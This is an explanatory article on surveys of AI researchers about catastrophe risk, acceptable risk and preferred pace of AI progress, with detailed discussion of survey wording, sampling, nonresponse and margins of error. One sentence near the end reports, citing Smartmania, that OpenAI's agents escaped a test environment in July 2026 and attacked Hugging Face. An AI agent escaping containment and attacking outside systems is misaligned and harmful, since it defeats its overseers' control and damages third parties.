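# How much catastrophe risk AI researchers say is acceptable, and how fast they want AI to advance

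## What do surveys of AI researchers ask about risk and pace?

In surveys of AI researchers, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) give their views on when machines will match human abilities, how good or bad the consequences will be, and what society should do about it. Such surveys go back to the early 1970s. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has carried out four times since 2016. Pollsters first asked about dates and outcomes, and later began asking whether work on AI should speed up, slow down or stop.

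Three quantities in the answers are easy to confuse. Estimated risk is the probability a respondent gives to AI causing a catastrophe. People in the field often call this p(doom) when the catastrophe is human extinction or something as bad. Acceptable risk, or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the respondent would still want development to continue. Preferred pace is the speed of AI progress the respondent thinks best, relative to the present speed.

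A hypothetical researcher, Maria, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5%. She would want development to continue even at 10%, because she expects AI to help cure diseases that kill millions of people. Yet when asked how fast AI should advance, she answers "somewhat slower", because she thinks a few extra years of safety research would lower the risk with modest downsides. She finds the present risk acceptable, but someone who saw only that last answer might conclude otherwise. Her preferred pace depends on her belief about how large the risk is, her value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and her guess about what slowing down would achieve.

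### Five kinds of question

A pollster could ask Maria about risk and pace in at least five ways. The questions in italics are illustrations, not quotations from any survey.

The most direct question asks for a number: *What is the highest probability of human extinction at which you would still want AI development to continue?* Of the five questions, only this one measures acceptable risk itself, but the answer is hard to interpret unless the wording fixes the period and the alternative. The period matters because accepting a 1% risk each year for fifty years means accepting a total risk of about 40% (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>), rather than 1% in all. The alternative matters because giving up AI for good is a larger sacrifice than waiting two years. People also handle small probabilities badly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment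 in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Graduates who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower figures. The experiment tested estimates of risk rather than limits on acceptable risk, but there is no obvious reason why limits would be steadier.

A faster-or-slower scale requires less arithmetic. Respondents say whether AI progress over the next five years should be much slower than now, somewhat slower, about the same, somewhat faster or much faster. In ESPAI's 2023 version, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry that a slowdown would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which might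 well decide the answer if the question were about one company or country. The scale shows the direction and rough strength of a preference, but it has no option for a halt and does not show how much risk a respondent would accept. Answers are also relative to the speed at the time of the survey, so someone who chose the current speed in 2023 endorsed that year's speed.

A conditional pause is a halt that the respondent supports only if a stated condition holds. For example, a survey might ask, *If tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, should its developer stop training stronger models until it had a safeguard?* A yes identifies a warning sign that would change the respondent's mind, but not how likely she thinks that sign is. Two people can both answer yes even if one expects the pause next year and the other never expects it. The answer also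 doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because respondents may disagree widely about how likely catastrophe would be after the same discovery. A one-line question has little room to specify who decides that the condition holds or what would end the pause, though much depends on both.

Surveys also use a yes-or-no question about halting: *Should all developers stop training AI systems more capable than today's?* Anyone can answer it, so it is useful for comparing researchers with the public. But people may answer no because they think the risk is negligible, because they think it is high but worth taking, or because they would welcome a halt but expect others to cheat. Reporting can also obscure how many researchers want a halt. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, led with one combined share for researchers who favour slowing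 or stopping "frontier" development, meaning work on the most capable systems.

Finally, a pollster can ask for a preferred date, as in "In what year, if ever, would you like artificial general intelligence to exist for the first time?" The answer is most useful alongside the same person's forecast. Someone who expects it in 2032 and would like it in 2060 wants a delay of 28 years. Without the forecast, a reader couldn't tell whether an answer of 2060 was a wish for slower or faster progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a bar chart of desired timelines by group.

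None of the five asks how likely a catastrophe is, so pollsters have to ask that separately, and their wording also varies. In ESPAI, catastrophe means human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humans. In 2023 Grace and colleagues used three versions of the question, and each respondent saw only one. The first asked about future AI advances in general, the second asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third set a limit of 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, everyone who finished also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which provides a check. Estimates from well-known individuals don't answer a commonly worded question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, and some people on the list may mean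 extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control. All of these figures are estimates of the risk, not limits on how much risk is acceptable.

### HLMI and AGI

Survey questions about when advanced AI will arrive, and many about its outcomes, need a term for it. ESPAI uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to judge whether HLMI is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

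"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) originally meant something easier to achieve. Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) kept the abbreviation but asked most of their respondents about "human-level" machine intelligence, which arrives when machines collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forecasts that use different definitions are forecasts of different events. Even events that sound nearly the same can get very different dates. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the aggregate forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116.

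The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. It roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat it as a family of related concepts. Some of the definitions they collect are based on economically valuable work, others on the independent pursuit of goals or the automation of AI research.

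The difference affects which questions a survey can usefully ask. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI and machine-learning papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, gives the poll's definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Since 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, it makes little sense to ask them when they would prefer it to arrive or whether developers should pause before reaching it.

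### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 these were two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and by 2023 they were five conferences and a journal. Publication is easy to verify, and the rule brings in many researchers with no special interest in catastrophe. But it selects for technical skill, and Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting. Most respondents are also academics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 82% of respondents in the 2016 round worked in academia and 21% in industry.

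Surveys can also identify AI researchers by their membership of a professional society. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.

Other surveys sample people who have studied AI risk. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two surveys of safety and governance specialists, with 44 replies from about 117 people and 75 from 135. For the smaller one, the organiser wrote to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached the rest through contacts at five other organisations. Such specialists know the arguments about risk well, and some presumably entered the field because they were already worried by them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (in which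 experts answer over several rounds), also defines its experts by their work on AI risk, and 269 of the 272 had at least two years of it. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

Staff of those companies see the newest systems first, but are hard for outsiders to sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, recorded interviews with 22 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. It found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative; members of safety teams are over-represented.

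The choice of whom to survey can affect the results, even when the question is the same. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the chance that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average answer was 24% among attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among authors from a list of the 100 most-cited in the field, and 6% among members of the Greek society.

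*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a wider gap. Before the event, an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted ESPAI question. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap, since people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to have thought about it already. But the two polls also differed in wording and answer format, and AI had advanced for more than two years between them.

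### Averages and missing answers

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The two differ when a few answers lie far out on one side. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI had an even chance of existing. Their median answer was 2040 and their mean was 2081, because nobody could choose a year before 2012 but the form allowed years up to 5000. Risk estimates are skewed in the same direction, since they can't go below zero and a minority are near the top of the scale. ESPAI's 2023 question could therefore produce a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

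Most researchers invited to these surveys do not reply, so the results may suffer from nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. About 21% replied to ESPAI in 2016. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. Smartmania reports a response rate of about 10% for the 2024 round.

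Some researchers have checked whether the people who answer their surveys differ from those who don't. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues kept the topic out of the invitation and then compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. They judged the differences small, although respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents, and more often academics. These comparisons can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents with the same career hold different opinions. Müller and Bostrom tried to compare opinions directly by pressing 28 non-respondents to answer, but only three did, too few to draw a conclusion. People who reject a survey's premise will rarely appear in its results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to answer Müller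 and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased and a waste of time.

### The main surveys

The respondent totals for ESPAI come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the survey's 2024 round. AI Impacts didn't release the results of that round until September 2026, so they reflect opinions from almost two years earlier.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Questions on risk and pace include |
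|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Conference attendees, members of a Greek AI society, most-cited AI authors | 170 | Estimated risk |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | Estimated risk; priority of safety research |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, with a corrected form in March 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, plus a panel from 2016 | 524 authors (296 in the forecasts); 84 in the panel | Estimated risk |
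| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Estimated risk; priority of safety research |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Estimated risk; priority of safety research; faster-or-slower scale |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | Estimated risk |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | Authors of AI and machine-learning papers, preprints included | 103 | Plausibility of a major risk; whether to slow development |

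These questions grew out of polls about when AI would match human intelligence. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists published in 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked how many years it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. He also asked about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, which about half of those who answered called negligible. Later polls were small. Müller and Bostrom count 21 respondents in one from 2009 and 35 in another from 2011. Their own questionnaire of 2012–13 covered promising research approaches, the arrival of HLMI, the step from there to superintelligence, and the long-run effect on humanity, but not what anyone should do. In the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research on minimising AI's risks; 48% wanted more priority for it and 12% less. They did not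 ask how fast AI should advance, and a respondent could want more safety research at any speed of progress. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again, chiefly to see whether their forecasts had changed. ESPAI did include a question on how fast respondents would like AI to advance in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old and two widely publicised open letters on AI risk were in circulation.

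## What pace of AI progress do published AI researchers prefer?

Researchers who publish at the leading AI venues disagree about whether AI should advance faster or slower, and neither group is close to a majority. In 2023, four in five chose the current speed or the option one step faster or slower. The evidence comes from the October 2023 and December 2024 rounds of ESPAI. How reliable it is depends on how AI Impacts found its respondents and what it asked them.

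### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these authors and wrote to all of them. A year earlier they had written only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. Where they checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the full sample, so adding venues probably didn't change the results much.

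Before the main mailing, the survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. They then sent four or five reminders and closed the survey on 24 October, thirteen days after the first invitations.

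The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is too short to ask every respondent every question. AI Impacts explains that it therefore puts most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because each subset is random, it should resemble the whole group of respondents, apart from sampling error. That error is larger for smaller subsets, which matters when comparing the two rounds.

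Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of a question about when HLMI will arrive. They asked some how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked others how likely it would be after fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. They report only one wording of the pace question, so we can't tell from their results how much a different wording would have changed the answers.

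Most of the data cleaning concerned numerical answers. Grace and colleagues changed "2033" to 10 where the form asked for a number of years. They also deleted answers in which the probability that something had happened fell over time, a mistake that 196 people made. The pace question is multiple choice and needed none of these corrections.

AI Impacts cleaned its data more heavily in the 2024 round. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. It then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

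### What respondents answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents answered as follows.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents, October 2023 | Share preferring this rate or a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 34.7% |
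| Current speed | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 84.4% |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 100% |

In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress, although the most common single answer was "somewhat slower". More people favored faster progress only because about three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". A journalist could accurately report that more researchers want to speed up than slow down, that 61.6% don't want to speed up, or that 65.3% don't want to slow down.

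The median answer is the current speed, although only about a quarter of respondents like it best. If each respondent likes a speed less the further it is from her favourite, the current speed would beat "somewhat slower" in a vote by 65.3% to 34.7%, because everyone who wants faster progress would vote for the current speed. It would also beat "somewhat faster", by 61.6% to 38.4%.

The group that preferred faster progress led by 3.7 points, but this may be sampling error, so it is safer to describe the two groups as about equal in size. Grace and colleagues report the shares but not how many people answered the question. The 95% margin of error on the lead would be about 4.5 points if half of the 2,778 respondents answered, and about 6.4 points if a quarter did. The lead would exceed its margin only if nearly everyone answered, which would make the margin 3.2 points.

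Researchers agreed far more about safety research than about pace. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, and Portfolio puts the figure for 2024 at 72%. Only 34.7% wanted slower progress in 2023, so even if all of them also wanted more safety research, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Some of them may think the extra research would make slowing down unnecessary, though neither question covered that.

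### Did opinion move by December 2024?

Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 34% of respondents wanted faster progress, 29% wanted the current speed and 34% wanted slower progress. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, which leaves about 25% who chose "somewhat slower", down from 29.9%. Portfolio doesn't split the respondents who wanted faster progress into "somewhat" and "much".

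Its three main figures add up to 97%. Rounding can explain a gap of at most 1.5 points, so either one of the figures is wrong or some respondents gave an answer outside the three groups. If all three missing points belonged to the group that wants faster progress, that group's share would be about 37%, close to the 38.4% in 2023.

Whether any of the changes exceeds sampling error depends on how many people answered in each round, and Portfolio gives no number for the pace question either. But it is possible to work out the margin for several plausible numbers. If a share is *p*<sub>1</sub> among *n*<sub>1</sub> people in the first round and *p*<sub>2</sub> among *n*<sub>2</sub> people in the second, the 95% margin of error on the change is

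1.96 × √[ *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> ].

If half of the respondents in each round saw the question, 1,389 people saw it in 2023 and 790 in 2024. The share answering "much slower" rose from 4.8% to 9%, a change of 4.2 points. The margin of error for that change is 2.3 points, so it is larger than chance would usually produce. The table repeats the calculation for the other answers, and for the case in which only a quarter of respondents saw the question.

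| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | Change in points | Margin if half answered | Margin if a quarter answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% | +4.2 | ±2.3 | ±3.2 |
| Much or somewhat slower | 34.7% | 34% | −0.7 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% | +2.1 | ±3.9 | ±5.6 |
| Much or somewhat faster | 38.4% | 34% | −4.4 | ±4.2 | ±5.9 |

The rise in "much slower" is probably more than sampling error, although the slower camp as a whole did not grow. The rise would exceed its margin of error as long as roughly a fifth of respondents in each round answered the question, even if the 9% is really 8.5% rounded up. In the 2023 round, at least that share answered related questions about safety research (1,329 people) and other people's views (671 people). The fall in the faster camp is much less certain. It barely exceeds its margin of error if half of the respondents answered, and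 the missing three points could eliminate it.

Sampling error could have produced the four-point rise in "much slower", but so could the drop in response rate from 15% to 10% between the rounds. If people with strong opinions are more willing to fill in a survey, that drop could have raised the share without anyone changing their mind. In that case "much faster" should have risen too, and the full 2024 distribution would show whether it did.

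The current speed of AI progress, which researchers used as their reference point, also changed. Suppose Maria, the hypothetical researcher who accepts the present risk but would like somewhat slower progress, has a fixed speed in mind. If AI speeds up during 2024, that speed becomes "much slower" than the current one, and her answer changes although her opinion doesn't. Researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner, and the aggregate forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042 between the rounds. But a faster reference point should also have moved some people from "current speed" to "somewhat slower", making the slower camp larger. The slower camp didn't grow, so the change in reference point can't be the whole explanation, unless other people moved in the opposite direction. A simpler reading is that some researchers who already wanted slower progress came to want it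 more strongly, while the balance between the camps stayed about the same.

### What the question does and doesn't measure

The instruction to assume that a change in speed affects all projects equally removes the fear that slowing down would give a less careful rival the lead. It also removes one reason to want faster progress, because a speed-up that helps rivals just as much would not help a respondent's own country reach advanced AI first.

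Real slowdowns rarely affect everyone equally. A law binds companies in one country, and a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it. A respondent who chose "somewhat slower" on the assumption that everyone slows down might well oppose a law that applied only to American companies. The 34.7% therefore doesn't measure support for any particular policy, and it probably overstates support for slowing down alone. The question also doesn't specify what would cause the slowdown, and few people would be equally happy with a treaty, a chip shortage and a recession.

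The words "all projects" are also ambiguous. Many people who want to slow AI down want safety research to catch up with capabilities research. If "all projects" includes safety projects, safety research slows down too, and the delay does less to help it catch up. Respondents who read the instruction literally had less reason to choose "slower" than those who assumed that safety research would continue at full speed. Grace and colleagues distinguish safety research from capabilities research elsewhere in the survey, but not in this question.

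"Most optimistic" is even vaguer. A researcher could read the question as asking which speed of AI progress would be best for humanity if they could set it, or as asking which speed they would be most encouraged to hear about. The same person might answer these differently. For example, news of fast progress might make a researcher optimistic because it would suggest that the technical problems had turned out to be manageable, even if they didn't want anyone to push for more speed.

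The phrase also doesn't specify what the optimism is about. A person may choose "slower" because she fears human extinction, or because she thinks schools, courts and newspapers need time to adapt. Many respondents worried about ordinary harms. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality. A person may choose "faster" because she expects new medicines, or because she thinks the dangers are imaginary. The question asks about humanity's future, so respondents are supposed to ignore their own interests, such as their careers or an illness they hope AI will cure, but some will have considered them anyway.

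The 2023 figures don't settle the debate about whether AI development needs a pause, because the scale had no option for a halt. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, nevertheless presented them as an answer to that debate. Anyone who wanted AI development to stop for the whole five years would presumably have chosen "much slower", so that group was probably no larger than 4.8% in 2023. Someone who wanted a one-year pause might reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower", because stopping for a year and then continuing at the old speed would reduce progress over five years by about a fifth.

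### How far can the sample be trusted?

Most criticism of ESPAI concerns the people who didn't reply. When Grace posted the 2023 results on a forum under the title *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly doubted the value of a survey that 85% of invitees had ignored. She argued that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about the risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who replied.

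AI Impacts replies, first, that a 15% response rate is normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers that got 4%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives further support. Its survey, sent in May 2024 to authors who had published at the same six venues in 2022, also offered the equivalent of $50 and kept the precise topic out of the invitation. Of those who received the invitation, 6.2% ended up in the sample. Some may have been tired of surveys, as AI Impacts had written to people from the same venues seven months before.

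But a normal response rate doesn't show that the people who didn't respond agree with those who did. AI Impacts has better evidence on whether the topic put people off. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few people, then, can have left because the questions annoyed them. Some may have recognised AI Impacts as part of the AI safety community and deleted the email, although the response rate was similar when the invitation carried different logos and affiliations.

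AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about these effects, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%.

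That check concerns estimated risk, and AI Impacts reports no equivalent for preferred pace. Assuming that all of the 10.3% wanted slower progress, which is surely an exaggeration, gives an upper limit on the effect. Without them, 27% of the remaining respondents would still want slower progress and 43% would want faster progress. A high response rate from the safety community therefore can't account for the whole group that wants slower progress, but it might have hidden a clear lead for the group that wants faster progress.

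People who dislike the survey could have a similar effect by declining to take it. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents. It thinks that figure is too high. If the figure were right, about 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted would have refused for this reason. If all of them wanted faster progress, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the true shares would be about 44% for faster and 32% for slower. Neither camp would have a majority even then, but they would no longer be nearly tied.

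The bias could also run the other way, as Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of experts may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Publishing at an AI conference usually takes years of work on AI, and people who expect little good from the technology are less likely to do that work. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from the choice of population rather than from who replied.

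Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. Women made up about one in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted and replied at about 66% of the average rate. They expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Even if the share of women who want slower progress were 20 points higher or lower than the share of men, their low response rate would shift the total by less than one point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so AI Impacts argues that a perfectly balanced sample would show more concern about risk. It is uncertain whether such a sample would also favour slower progress. In discussing the pace question, Grace and colleagues give only totals for the whole sample, with no breakdown by region, seniority or employer.

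These criticisms all apply more strongly to the 2024 round because fewer people replied. Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts thinks staff at the companies building the most capable systems are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes its names. These staff have a financial stake in rapid progress, but they also see new systems first, so it isn't obvious whether including them would shift the results toward faster or slower progress. They are probably too few to change the totals much. Their absence matters more to readers who want to know what the people who determine the pace of AI progress think of it.

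Finally, the 2024 answers predate the events of 2026. Smartmania reports that in July of that year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. AI Impacts would have to run the survey again to answer this criticism. In one newer poll, from October 2026, almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech. But that poll had so few respondents, and asked a different question, that it can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

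## Do researchers who expect more risk want slower progress?

Many researchers who see a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI don't want AI progress to slow down. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only 34% wanted slower progress, so at least a third of that 51% did not. It is much harder to say whether researchers who expect more risk are more likely to want slower progress, because the main results give only separate totals for the two questions.

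### How much risk researchers expect

Almost everyone who took the 2023 survey estimated the chance of a catastrophe twice. For one estimate, they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they answered one of the three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment at the end of the survey. The table combines Grace and colleagues' results for 2022 and 2023 with Portfolio's results for 2024.

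| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
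| All three wordings together | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column includes people who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues sometimes say these people gave estimates "greater than 10%", but that can't be right for the question about control, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

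The answers to the different questions seem inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one kind of the second. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a higher mean answer, 19.4% against 16.2%. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap of 3.2 points exceeds its margin of error of about 2.3 points, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

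The outcome question produced a mean of only 9%, although largely the same people answered it. The instruction to assume that HLMI will exist is unlikely to have lowered their estimates, since a world without HLMI is presumably safer. The answer format more likely explains the low mean. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes can't give more to one without giving less to the others, and seeing the full list reminds them of four ways things could turn out less badly.

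How researchers' worry seems to be changing also depends on which question they are asked. The mean answer to the outcome question fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the means for the two extinction questions that AI Impacts used in both years moved by about one percentage point or less.

Researchers' risk estimates probably rose a little between 2023 and 2024. The median on the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but that overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 47% had already given 10% or more in 2023. If another three people in every hundred had done the same, the median would have reached 10% that year. Combining the three wordings gives a steadier comparison. The share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the margin of error on that change is about 3 points. This comparison assumes that AI Impacts distributed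 the three wordings in similar proportions both times.

### What the totals can prove

In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and 34% wanted slower progress. So at least 17% of respondents gave a catastrophe that high a chance but didn't want slower progress. The share is exactly 17% if everyone who wanted slower progress also gave at least a 10% chance, and higher otherwise.

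If *a*% of respondents gave at least 10% and *s*% want slower progress, then at least (*a* − *s*)% gave at least 10% but don't want slower progress. The next table applies this formula to both rounds. Its margins of error assume that a quarter of respondents answered the pace question, and treat the two sets of answers as separate random samples.

| Round and risk question | Gave 10% or more | Wanted slower progress | Minimum who gave 10% or more and did not want slower progress | Margin of error |
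|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, "extremely bad" outcome | 38% | 34.7% | 3.3% | ±4.0 |
| 2023, within 100 years | 41.2% | 34.7% | 6.5% | ±5.2 |
| 2023, future AI advances | 47% | 34.7% | 12.3% | ±4.4 |
| 2023, inability to control AI | 51.4% | 34.7% | 16.7% | ±5.2 |
| 2024, three wordings together | 51% | 34% | 17% | ±5.3 |

The minimum for 2023 therefore ranges from about 3% to 17%, depending on the wording. The lowest figure, from the outcome question, is within its margin of error, so only the other wordings show that there was any such group.

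The calculation also assumes that the people who answered the pace question resemble those who answered the risk question. This is reasonable because AI Impacts assigned questions at random, but the result describes respondents as a group rather than identifiable people, and it doesn't cover researchers who ignored the survey. The reported pace answers for 2024 also add up to only 97%. The pace question had an "other" option, which 29 people chose in 2023 and which Grace and colleagues left out of their percentages, so the missing three points may be people who chose it in 2024. If all of them wanted slower progress, the minimum would fall from 17% to 14%.

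These figures are minimums, and the true overlap could be far larger. If pace preferences were unrelated to risk estimates, 66% of people with high estimates would not want slower progress, the same share as among everyone else, and they would make up 34% of all respondents. If people with high estimates were less keen on slowing down than others, the figure could be as high as 51%. When each person is classed only by whether their estimate is above or below 10% and whether they want slower progress, the 2024 totals fit any correlation between about −0.73 and +0.70. Worried people are probably at least somewhat keener on slowing down, in which case the true figure lies between 17% and 34%.

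The totals don't show that anyone who gave at least 10% wants faster progress, because the 17 people in the imaginary room could all be among the 29% who chose the current speed. They also don't show that anyone resembles Maria, the hypothetical researcher who puts the risk at 5% and would like somewhat slower progress, because everyone who wants slower progress might have given at least 10%. Nor do they show what speed the most worried researchers want. About 26% of the 2024 respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 25% chance, and all of them could be among the 34% who wanted slower progress.

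If the pace researchers want depended only on their risk estimates, and they all used the same cut-off, the 34% who want slower progress would be the 34% with the highest estimates. Since 26% put the risk at 25% or more and 51% put it at 10% or more, the cut-off would lie between 10% and 25%. Researchers surely don't all use the same cut-off, but even this closest possible link between risk and pace would leave many people content with the current speed, or a faster one, at a risk of about 10%.

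### What is known about individuals

Measuring the link directly would require comparing each person's risk estimate with the same person's preferred pace. Grace and colleagues don't make this comparison in the main text of their preprint or of the October 2025 journal version, but they have published the anonymised survey answers, so other researchers could. Almost everyone answered the outcome question, so nearly all of those who answered the pace question also estimated the risk. With a quarter of the 2023 respondents, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.07 either way, small enough to distinguish a modest link from none.

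The closest published results on this question compare respondents' estimates of catastrophe with their overall expectations. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That works out to 33% of all respondents. Since 57.8% of all respondents saw a risk that large, more than half of the people who did so still expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones. Among pessimists, 58.6% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

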